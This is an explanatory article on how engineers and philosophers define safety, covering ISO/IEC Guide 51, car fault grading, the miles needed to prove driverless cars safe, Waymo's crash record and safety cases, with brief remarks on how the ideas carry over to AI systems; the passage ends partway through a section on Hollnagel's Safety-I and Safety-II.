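# What "safety" means for digital and AI systems, and how it differs from physical safety

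## What do engineers mean by "safe"?

In engineering, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Harm here means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. The idea developed around things that can crush, burn or poison people, such as presses, boilers and chemical plants. People have since applied the word to software, online platforms and artificial intelligence, where "AI safety" may refer to a chatbot's bad advice, criminal misuse of a model or humans losing control of a machine. How much of the engineering meaning applies to these newer uses is disputed.

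The usual source for engineers' definition of "safe" is ISO/IEC Guide 51, whose current edition is *Safety aspects* (2014). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, wrote it for the committees that draft standards for everything from lifts to medical devices. A guide of this kind needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote on it, so its wording is a broad compromise.

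### From harm to risk

The definitions build on one another, starting with harm, which covers injury to people, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

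A workshop press, for example, stamps brackets out of sheet steel. Each time the operator pushes a pedal, a heavy slide drops onto a shaped block called a die. The operator feeds in the sheet and lifts out the bracket by hand. The main harm to worry about is a crushed hand, but damage to property, such as a shattered die, and to the environment, such as hydraulic oil in the drain, also counts. The hazard is the closing gap between the slide and the die. An earlier edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), lists "crushing hazard" and "cutting hazard" among its examples, and a press has both.

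The hazard exists even when the workshop is locked and empty. The hazardous situation begins when the operator reaches into the gap, although nothing has gone wrong yet. The hazardous event occurs if the slide comes down at that moment, because a foot slipped onto the pedal or a valve stuck. The operator may still avoid harm by pulling the hand away in time.

ISO/IEC split the probability of harm along the same lines. It depends on the exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of a hazardous event, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. They prescribe no formula for combining the three. The simplest is to multiply:

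*crushed hands per year = reaches into the gap per year × chance that the slide falls during a reach × chance that the hand does not get out*

As an invented example, say the operator reaches into the press 20,000 times a year, the slide falls unexpectedly during one reach in a million, and the operator fails to pull the hand out in time in nine of ten falls. That gives 0.018 crushed hands a year per press, so a factory with 55 such presses should expect about one a year.

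An engineer can bolt a fixed guard around the die, with a slot that admits sheet steel but not fingers, and add a chute to carry the brackets out. The slide is as heavy as before and comes down just as hard, so the hazard is unchanged. But nobody reaches into the die anymore, so nobody is exposed to the hazard. Without exposure there is no hazardous situation, and the risk of a crushed hand from this hazard is zero.

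But "nobody can reach it" is a hard condition to meet. ISO/IEC want hazards identified in installation, maintenance, repair and disposal as well as in normal running, so the condition must also cover the fitter who opens the guard to change the die. They also want drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use the supplier did not intend but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour. One example is an operator who takes the guard off because it slows the work down. ISO/IEC note that even well-designed guards can fail and that people may not follow instructions. If the guard is off for one reach in a hundred, the expected number of crushed hands rises from zero to 0.00018 a year, or about one in 5,600 years of running a single press.

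### A line drawn through risk

That figure alone does not show whether the press is safe. In the engineering sense, a product is safe when its residual risk, the risk left after the designer has taken every planned measure, is at or below the tolerable level. ISO/IEC note that every product carries some risk, so they call it a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, as the general public often does.

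Suppose a society accepts one crushed hand per 1,000 press-years. The unguarded press, at 18 per 1,000, is unsafe, while the press whose guard sometimes comes off, at 0.18 per 1,000, is safe. If the society later accepts only one per 10,000, the second press becomes unsafe, at 1.8 per 10,000, even though the press itself hasn't changed.

The first edition of the Guide, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), separates evaluating risk from judging safety. Evaluating risk means working out how probable and how severe the harm is, which ISO/IEC called "an empirical scientific activity". Judging safety means deciding whether that risk is acceptable, which ISO/IEC tied to factors such as the socio-economic and educational background of the society concerned. Two engineers can therefore agree on every measurement of a press and still disagree about whether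 it is safe, without either making a mistake.

The 2014 definition of tolerable risk mentions only the values of society, but ISO/IEC later list other factors that can determine it: the balance between the ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, its suitability for its purpose, and cost effectiveness. They conclude that the tolerable level needs review, particularly when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement economically feasible. A risk may therefore stop being tolerable once the remedy becomes affordable. ISO/IEC do not say who decides for society when its values conflict, an omission that matters much more for AI than for presses.

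A clean record does not prove that a product is safe either. ISO/IEC warn drafters that no past incidents, or only a few accidents, does not necessarily mean low risk. At a rate of 0.018 crushed hands a year, a workshop with one unguarded press would most likely go decades without an injury.

The Guide formally defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, but its clause on how to use the word "safe" describes the state of being protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This second description leaves out hazards that nobody has noticed, which still produce risk and so count under the formal definition. It also leaves out hazards that are very unlikely to cause harm but would kill thousands if they did, although many societies would find that risk intolerable. The clause is presumably worded this way because engineers can only assess hazards they have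 recognised. The formal definition is still the better one to use, especially for a technology whose hazards are not all known.

### How the wording has changed

The core idea has been stable since 1990. The three editions compare as follows, with the longer definitions shortened.

| | 1990 | 1999 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | freedom from unacceptable risk of harm | freedom from unacceptable risk | freedom from risk which is not tolerable |
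| Harm | physical injury, or damage to health or property | physical injury, or damage to health, property or the environment | injury, or damage to health, property or the environment |
| Risk | probable rate at which a hazard causes harm, and the severity of the harm | probability of harm combined with its severity | probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Where the threshold comes from | current values of society | current values of society | current values of society |

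The change from "unacceptable risk of harm" to "risk which is not tolerable" is small. Risk already means risk of harm, so "of harm" was redundant in the 1990 version, and the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The substantive changes are in the row for harm. The 1999 edition added the environment, and the 2014 edition removed "physical" before "injury", which leaves some room to count psychological injury.

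The table does not show one other change. In 1999 ISO/IEC defined a "harmful event" as one in which a hazardous situation results in harm. In 2014 it replaced this term with "hazardous event", which only has to be capable of causing harm. The newer term therefore covers near misses that the older one excluded, such as when the slide drops and the operator's hand gets out with a centimetre to spare.

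No later edition appears to have replaced the 2014 one. A periodic review was under way in October 2024, and the catalogue of Serbia's standards body has listed ISO/IEC's 2014 text as "standard confirmed" since 14 July 2025. New documents still build on it. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) adopts the 2014 edition's definitions and adds its own. It deals with people and machines that jointly keep risk down, and takes machine learning and autonomy into account.

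### Advice against the word "safe"

In Clause 4 of the Guide, ISO/IEC advise writers of standards to avoid "safety" and "safe" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information. Readers are likely to take the words as an assurance that there is no risk. Writers should name the objective instead, using "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" rather than "safe floor-covering".

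The advice is about honesty as much as style. Nobody can honestly promise a "safe floor-covering", since people trip as well as slip, but "slip resistant" covers only one hazard, and a laboratory can test it. Elsewhere in the Guide, ISO/IEC similarly advise drafters to state requirements as performance that somebody can verify, such as a stopping distance in metres for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h.

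ISO/IEC have discouraged the adjective "safe" but never banned it. In 1990 they conceded that it was "not incorrect", but called it uninformative and liable to mislead. In 1999 they advised against it in all cases, and in 2014 they narrowed the advice to cases where the word adds nothing. They still use it themselves, for instance in "inherently safe design", which means removing a hazard or reducing a risk by changing the product rather than adding a guard.

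Electropedia's *safety* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary of electrotechnology, notes that the definition of the word may shift in compound terms, gradually in "machinery safety" and completely in "safety belt" or "functional safety". It adds that many languages have a single word for safety and security (protection against attack and misuse). "AI safety" is also a compound, and its meaning cannot be worked out from "AI" and "safety" alone.

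### Safe and reliable

Reliability is how consistently a component or system meets its specification. It differs from safety, but the two are easy to confuse because machines that break down often hurt people. IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, distinguishes reliability, which concerns whether a system performs its intended function, from safety, which concerns whether it causes unintended harm.

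The unguarded press can be perfectly reliable and still unsafe. If the pedal, valve and slide never fail, the slide comes down every time someone presses the pedal, exactly as specified, even when a hand is under it. Repairing or improving the parts would not prevent the injury, because none of them is at fault.

For the opposite case, *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, borrows an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it is less likely to burst. But if it does burst, it may do so at a much higher pressure and explode more violently. In the Guide's terms, the builder has reduced the probability of harm but increased its severity, so the risk could rise or fall. A relief valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high is the better choice. With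 the valve in place, the builder can use thinner, less reliable walls and still have a safe tank.

A whole machine can also be unreliable but safe. If the slide of a press stops immediately whenever dust blocks a sensor, the workshop will lose half a day's output, but the stopped slide won't injure anyone.

The distinction applies directly to AI, where it requires three more terms. A model is the trained network, which turns inputs into outputs. A system is the model together with its software, users, organisation and surroundings. General-purpose AI is built for many tasks and sold without one fixed use.

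The chapter's example of a system is a delivery robot that drives along the pavement. Its pedestrian detector is a model, and the system also includes the speed controller, the brakes and the people on the pavement. If the robot goes too fast and does not recognise a pedestrian, the cause may be a wrong prediction by the detector, but it may equally be a bug in the controller or a fault in the brakes. *Safety* concludes that a machine-learned model cannot be unsafe by itself, because harm arises only when something or someone acts on its output, such as a motor or a physician who follows a recommendation. Designers should treat the model as an unreliable component and build the rest of the system so that its mistakes do not injure anybody.

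On that view, much of what is called safety work on models is reliability work. Higher accuracy means fewer mistakes. Robustness, which means that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, makes behaviour steadier in fog or poor light. Both help, as stronger tank walls do, but neither limits the damage when a mistake gets through. Another part of the system has to do that, as a relief valve does for a tank. The designer of a delivery robot knows where to put such a safeguard. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder job, because other people will build most of the systems around it, for uses the developer may never hear about.

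## How is a physical system shown to be safe enough?

The builder of a workshop press, unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, knows what the product is for. The usual engineering method starts from that knowledge. ISO/IEC set it out in five steps:

1. Identify the users and anyone else the product may affect. For the press these are the operator, the fitter who changes the die, the cleaner and perhaps an apprentice on a first day.
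2. State the intended use and work out the foreseeable misuse. The press stamps brackets from sheet steel, but people will also feed it sheet that is too thick and reach in to free a jammed bracket.
3. List the hazards at every stage of the product's life. During repairs, for instance, the slide may sink onto the fitter under its own weight.
4. Estimate the risk that each hazard poses to each group of people, and judge whether it is tolerable. A comparison with similar presses can help.
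5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it, then estimate again.

The return to step four matters because a remedy can create a new hazard. For example, the chute that carries brackets out of the press may have a sharp edge at shin height. ISO/IEC also want standards to explain how to check that a remedy works, for instance with a test method, and how to document the result.

The same press may need different safeguards depending on where it is used. An employer can train and supervise operators, but nobody supervises a hobbyist in a garage, where a child may also wander in. A manufacturer who sells to hobbyists therefore has to build more of the protection into the machine.

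### The order of measures

ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first among the remedies, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. On the press, the designer could shorten the slide's travel so that the gap never opens wider than a few millimetres, enough for sheet steel but too narrow for a finger. If the work needs a wider gap, the designer adds a fixed guard, or a light beam that stops the slide when a hand breaks it. The designer then uses the manual and a warning label to inform users of any remaining risk.

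The ranking favors measures that depend less on what happens after the press leaves the factory. A short stroke protects the operator on every shift, but guards come off and people ignore warnings. ISO/IEC therefore do not accept a warning as a substitute for a proper design or guard. The buyer can add training, protective gloves and supervision.

*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), a philosopher's account of engineering practice, gives another example of the same preference. Engineers would rather use fireproof materials than keep flammable ones cool. Removing the hazard also means designers don't have to predict how people will behave. Hansson notes that drivers of cars with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and that designers cannot meaningfully estimate the probability of such reactions to a new product.

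### Grading faults in cars

A car has far more possible faults than a press, and its maker cannot give them all the same attention. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers grade each hazardous event on three scales. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Exposure here means how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs.

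Together the three classes give an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, where D is the strictest. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the full grid, and the part for the worst injuries, S3, looks like this:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

"QM" stands for quality management, meaning that the maker's ordinary quality controls are enough.

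Suppose a fault in the steering motor could wrench the wheel round while the car is moving fast. The crash could kill (S3), cars spend much of their time at such speeds (E4), and the driver could hardly hold the wheel against the motor (C3), so the event gets level D. Now suppose the fault could occur only while the car is towing a trailer, which most drivers seldom do. Severity and controllability stay the same, but the crash could happen in a much smaller share of the car's driving, so exposure falls to E2 and the level falls to B.

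If none of the classes is zero, the grid amounts to adding the class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The first steering fault scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and the second 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. The standard's procedure excludes any event with a zero on any scale.

Severity, exposure and controllability correspond to three of the elements in ISO/IEC's account of risk. The remaining element is how often the hazardous event occurs. The integrity level addresses this by setting how much effort the engineers must put into keeping the fault rare.

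Two teams can still put the same event in different classes. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), guidance from an association of vehicle engineers, offers a method and example results, but only for collision hazards in systems that control a car's motion. Driverless cars raise a further difficulty because controllability, according to Electronic Design, means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. Engineers therefore cannot lower a driverless car's grade by counting on a driver to prevent harm.

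### Failure rates and redundancy

Engineers can often measure how often a physical part fails. Valves, relays and bearings fail because seals harden, contacts corrode and metal fatigues. Parts age at different rates, so their failures are scattered over time and engineers can count them. Suppose a manufacturer runs 1,000 identical valves for 1,000 hours each and ten stick. The failure rate is ten per million hours, so a valve on a press that runs 1,000 hours a year has about a 1% chance of sticking in any year. Old valves fail more often, so this figure holds only if the workshop replaces them before they wear out.

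With that rate, an engineer can calculate how much a second valve reduces the risk. If either valve can stop the slide and the two fail independently, the chance that both stick in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower than the chance for a single valve.

Multiplying the two valves' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in ten valve failures comes from dirty air that clogs both valves together, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 900. A mistake in the valve's design is worse, because both copies contain it and will stick under the same conditions. Engineers call failures caused by such mistakes systematic failures. All software failures are of this kind, because software does not wear out.

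Hansson points out that even a well-measured rate may be wrong, or may not apply in the setting where the engineer uses it. This is one reason for adding separate barriers even when engineers calculate that one would be enough. His example is the *Titanic*, whose hull had sixteen watertight compartments and could survive the flooding of four. People therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

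### As low as reasonably practicable

A designer can always add another valve, so the method needs a rule for when to stop. Under ISO/IEC guidance, the designer can stop once the risk is tolerable. British law is stricter. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers describe as reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The usual reading goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. Under that reading, an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

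The press whose guard is off for one reach in a hundred crushes 0.00018 hands a year. A switch that stops the press whenever the guard is open would prevent 0.0036 crushed hands over 20 years. If a crushed hand counts as a loss of £100,000, the switch is worth £360. A £500 switch would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but £500 is not grossly out of proportion to £360, so the employer should fit it. The employer could reasonably refuse a £50,000 robot arm that did the same job.

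The rule depends heavily on the estimate of the risk. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, on which lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would keep the lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. An engineer who applied the British rule mechanically would leave them off. Hansson's caution is more persuasive for a new design with no operating record than for a valve with a million hours of testing.

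### How many miles would prove it?

A driverless car is a new design of this kind, and the obvious way to get a record is to drive it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how far it would have to go. The benchmark was the 2013 American death rate for all motor vehicles, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Call the chance of getting through one mile without a death *R*. At the benchmark rate, *R* is 0.9999999891. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of getting through *n* miles without a death is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. A fleet no better than the benchmark could have a clean record over a short distance by luck. The distance has to be long enough that such luck would occur less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a confidence level *C* of 95%:

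*C = 1 − Rⁿ*

*n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles*

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

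Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does at least as well. For deaths, however, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list of safety engineers, notes that the calculation assumes nothing relevant changes over all those miles. It also notes that the calculation uses no information about the car except its mileage, even though no company would develop a car without taking many precautions first. The researcher and colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. This is closer to how engineers work, but the earlier confidence then needs its own evidence.

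### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven enough miles for its crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. The newest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be Waymo's own study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, through January 2025. The benchmark comes from human drivers' police-reported crashes and total mileage, matched to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and location.

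Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars, though for the rarest types a real difference could be too small to detect.

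Waymo has since published figures for 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025. Its cars were in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.90. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have been in about 38. The injury benchmark is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 73%.

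Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report a similar result in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They found 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. They counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. They had to judge which crashes to count, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. They included a crash if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain but left the scene. The study is only partly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the crash records came from companies' own reports to the federal regulator.

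The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The Austin figure means little because, as Collision Repair Mag reports, it is based on only about 555,000 miles, over which human drivers at the four-city average rate would have had about two crashes.

The result also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. The average human driver is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone, and often drives an old car. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who say that comparisons with this average mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found injury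 claims 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for people driving new cars with modern driver assistance. The age of the cars thus explains little of the difference. The study does not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says it cannot easily calculate a crash rate for them because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

These results apply to Waymo's cars in a few American cities with little snow, and the benchmarks exclude freeways. No other company publishes the mileage needed for the same calculation. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, but this method cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

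The figures also don't show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Infobae reports that Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's public comparison does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark also covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, so a fair test would need a death rate for the city streets where Waymo drives.

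### The safety case

A crash record also comes too late to justify putting the first cars on the road. Waymo says that its crash statistics do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It says it makes the claim that they are in a safety case, before it releases a new version. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of cars, medical systems and other products have since adopted them, and AI developers now write them for their most capable models.

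A safety case has a main claim, its context, an argument and evidence. For the press, the main claim might be that the machine is acceptably safe for stamping brackets in a workshop with trained staff. The argument divides this into smaller claims, one for each hazard, such as "the operator cannot reach the die while the slide is moving". The evidence might be a test showing that a rod as thin as a small finger does not fit through the slot in the guard. The argument must also include the reason the test supports the claim, for instance that the slot is the only way in. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI system's safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without such a reason. Engineers often draw the structure as a diagram so that reviewers can find the weak steps.

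This kind of argument suits regulators who set a goal and let the company show how it will meet it, rather than prescribing design details such as the thickness of a guard. It gives engineers room to deal with unusual designs, but it also lets a company write a persuasive document about a dangerous machine. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases where a company uses the safety case only to rubber-stamp a decision it has already made. They recommend starting the safety case when development starts and revising it until the system goes out of service. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because test aircraft did not crash.

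### What the method presupposes

The procedure, the calculations and the safety case all depend on four conditions:

- A stated use. Engineers show that a product is safe for a particular job in particular surroundings. For a driverless car, these surroundings are its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is designed to work properly. Waymo's record says almost nothing about driving in snow.
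- Known hazards. If nobody has thought of a fault, it has no place in the ISO 26262 grid and no guard against it. Spare strength and separate barriers give some protection against surprises, but only if they happen to stand in the way.
- Countable exposure. A rate needs something to divide by, such as reaches into a press, hours of running or miles of driving. It is much less obvious what to count when the hazard is something that people see on a screen.
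- A stable design. Past performance is evidence about the version that produced it. Waymo combines the miles from many software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for firm statistics on each. The software now on the road may be better than the average of those releases, or worse in some respect that has not yet caused a crash.

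## Why do safety experts disagree about the definition even for physical things?

Engineers can know everything about a machine's use, hazards, exposure and design and still disagree about whether it is safe, because they mean different things by "safe". The disagreement is older than modern AI, and its usual examples are bridges, chemicals and power stations. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance proposed that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable.

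Like ISO/IEC in 1990, Lowrance separated measuring a risk by observation and experiment from judging whether the risk is acceptable, which no experiment can determine. Lowrance gave a chapter to one example, the insecticide DDT. Scientists can estimate how much DDT builds up in birds and how many cases of malaria it prevents, but more measurement can't settle whether a country should accept the buildup in birds to prevent malaria.

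Philosophers have objected that people consider benefits when they accept a risk, but not when they call something safe. Most people would find it acceptable for a firefighter to enter a burning house to rescue a child, yet nobody would call the house safe. People may also refuse a one-in-a-billion risk from a food dye that doesn't improve the food, although the dye is safe by any ordinary standard. Lowrance's defenders could exclude benefits from the judgment of risk, but they would then need another standard for how much risk is too much. ISO/IEC's definition has the same weakness, since cost effectiveness can help determine which risks are tolerable.

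### No risk, or little enough

In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), the philosophers Möller, Hansson and Peterson distinguish an absolute sense of "safe", in which there is no risk of the harm, from a relative sense, in which the risk is low enough. A press is absolutely safe against crushed hands if nobody can ever reach the die, but at most relatively safe if its guard sometimes comes off.

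Everyday speech seems to favour the relative sense. *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2015) found that people often use "safe" in comparisons, as in "safer than", and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people also say that one glass is emptier than another, even though "empty" strictly means having nothing inside.

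Experts also distinguish between objective and subjective safety. A walker may feel safe on a rotten footbridge and be wrong, so safety cannot just be a feeling. But nobody can directly observe the bridge's true probability of collapse either. Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that every evaluation of risk is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge, so a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable. He proposes an "intersubjective" concept, based on the best judgement that informed people can reach together.

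Suppose a bridge falls because of a crack that no existing test could have found. Under Möller's concept, the bridge was safe until it fell, because it was safe by the best judgement available. Most people would say it had only seemed safe, which fits the objective concept better. But Möller's concept is more useful to an engineer who has to decide whether to open the bridge.

### Two bridges with the same number

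Möller, Hansson and Peterson argue that safety depends on the severity of the harm, its probability, and epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about how good our knowledge is. The usual view leaves out epistemic uncertainty and treats safety as the opposite of risk.

Imagine two bridges, each with an estimated chance of collapse of 1 in 10,000 a year. One follows an old design with thousands of copies and a century of records. The other uses a new material that engineers have barely studied. They think it 99% likely that the material is sound, in which case the bridge will practically never fall. They think it 1% likely that the material has a hidden flaw, in which case the chance of collapse is 1 in 100 a year:

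*0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000*

If safety is just low risk, the two bridge designs are equally safe. That is hard to dispute for someone who uses one bridge for a single year. But the designs differ when a country builds 1,000 bridges of each. With the old design, it can expect about one collapse every ten years. With the new design, it will most likely have none, but there is a 1% chance that a flaw will cause about ten collapses a year until somebody finds it.

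So far, the bridges differ only in how the probabilities are spread, which an ordinary risk analysis can handle. The 1% is harder to handle because it is an opinion about a material nobody has tested properly. If the right figure is 10%, the new bridge's chance of collapse is 1 in 1,000 a year. The old bridge's figure cannot be wrong by that much, because a century of records supports it. The old bridge is therefore safer on Möller, Hansson and Peterson's account, although the two estimates are the same.

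Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would reply that the engineers should include this doubt in their estimate. If 1% and 10% seem equally likely, they should use 5.5%, which makes the chance of collapse about 1 in 1,800 a year. The bridges then no longer have the same estimated risk, and ordinary risk gives the right answer. If the 1% was already an average over everything the engineers could imagine, adjusting for the doubt would count it twice. The true figure could also be lower than 1%.

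In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) thinks this asks too much of people, who cannot attach a probability to every belief and keep them all up to date. Engineers don't work that way either. In Hansson's account of design practice, they often use a safety factor, for instance by making a bridge strong enough for twice the heaviest load it will carry. The extra strength protects against heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, but also against a wrong theory of how the bridge might fail, unknown kinds of failure, and human error. The last three rarely come with a usable probability, and it is hard to correct a calculation for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

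Hansson argues for separate barriers because of the same doubt. Sweden plans to store nuclear waste in copper canisters, surrounded by clay and buried deep in rock, although the usual risk analysis would not call for all three barriers. Möller (2006), in *Safety and decision-making*, concludes from such practices that safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk.

A simpler explanation, though, is that engineers add barriers when a failure would be terrible because they know that unlikely things happen and that they make mistakes. They can do this without changing what they mean by "safe", so the practice shows that uncertainty should affect design, but not that it is part of the meaning of safety.

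Anyone who must choose today and cannot run more tests has good reason to choose the old bridge. But including uncertainty in the definition of safety creates a new problem. Suppose the old bridge's chance of collapse were 1 in 5,000. Someone would have to decide how much extra probability of collapse to accept in exchange for better knowledge, and specialists have no agreed way to do this.

### Is safety an inconsistent concept?

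Hansson has since made a more radical claim. In *Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept* (*Safety Science*, 2012), Hansson argues that the concept has two conflicting requirements. A safe thing should harm nobody, so every injury counts against calling it safe. But "safe" should also describe things that people can actually build, so it has to allow some injuries.

Sweden's road policy rules out some harms and accepts others. *This is Vision Zero*, a statement by Trafikverket, the Swedish transport administration, starts from the ethical position that traffic should kill nobody and leave nobody with a lifelong injury. It does not treat accidents themselves as the main problem, so the policy asks for zero deaths but tolerates dented cars and minor injuries.

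Whether this amounts to an inconsistency depends on how strictly one puts it. The following three statements cannot all be true:

- Nothing that might cause harm is safe.
- Everything might cause harm.
- Some things are safe.

ISO/IEC avoid the contradiction by rejecting the first statement. Someone who uses "safe" only in the absolute sense can avoid it by rejecting the third and treating safety as an ideal that real things approach. Both positions are consistent, so the argument fails against any definition that uses "safe" in only one sense.

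The objection is stronger against the way people use the word in practice, because they switch between senses. A company may call its plant safe because the expected number of deaths is below the official limit. If a worker dies, the company will call the death unacceptable and promise that it will never happen again, even though the limit allowed for some deaths. The company used the relative sense before the accident and the absolute sense after it. A standards committee can choose one sense for its own documents, but it cannot make the public understand the word that way.

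### When nothing happens

Even if experts agreed on a definition, they would still have to work out whether something meets it. They can record and count accidents, but safety consists of accidents that don't happen. If a factory press has never hurt anyone, it may be well guarded, or its operators may just have been lucky.

An injury-free record often does little to distinguish the two. The unguarded press in the earlier example has an 83% chance of going ten years without an injury, and the press whose guard sometimes comes off has a 99.8% chance. If an inspector knows that a workshop has one of these presses and thinks the two equally likely, ten years without an injury should raise the inspector's confidence that the press has a guard from 50% to only about 54%.

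Harm can also occur without anybody noticing it. Hansson's 2004 paper describes three hypothetical chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each. The first gives five people a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises leukaemia cases from 10 to 15. Hansson counts this as a detectable increase, although nobody can tell which patients the chemical made ill. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105. Chance alone can easily move that number by ten in either direction, so the five extra cases can't be distinguished from normal variation.

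Hansson adds a rule of thumb that studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if the increase is at least about 10% of the normal rate. The lifetime risk of a common fatal disease such as lung cancer is around 10%, so a chemical could kill nearly one in a hundred people exposed to it without even the most sensitive studies detecting the effect.

### Counting what goes right

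The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues in *Is safety a subject for science?* (2014) that people usually define safety by what happens when it is absent, but should define it by what happens when it is present. He therefore thinks researchers should study situations in which nothing goes wrong. In a book from the same year, he called the conventional approach "Safety-I", in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and his own "Safety-II", in which it means that as many things as possible go right.

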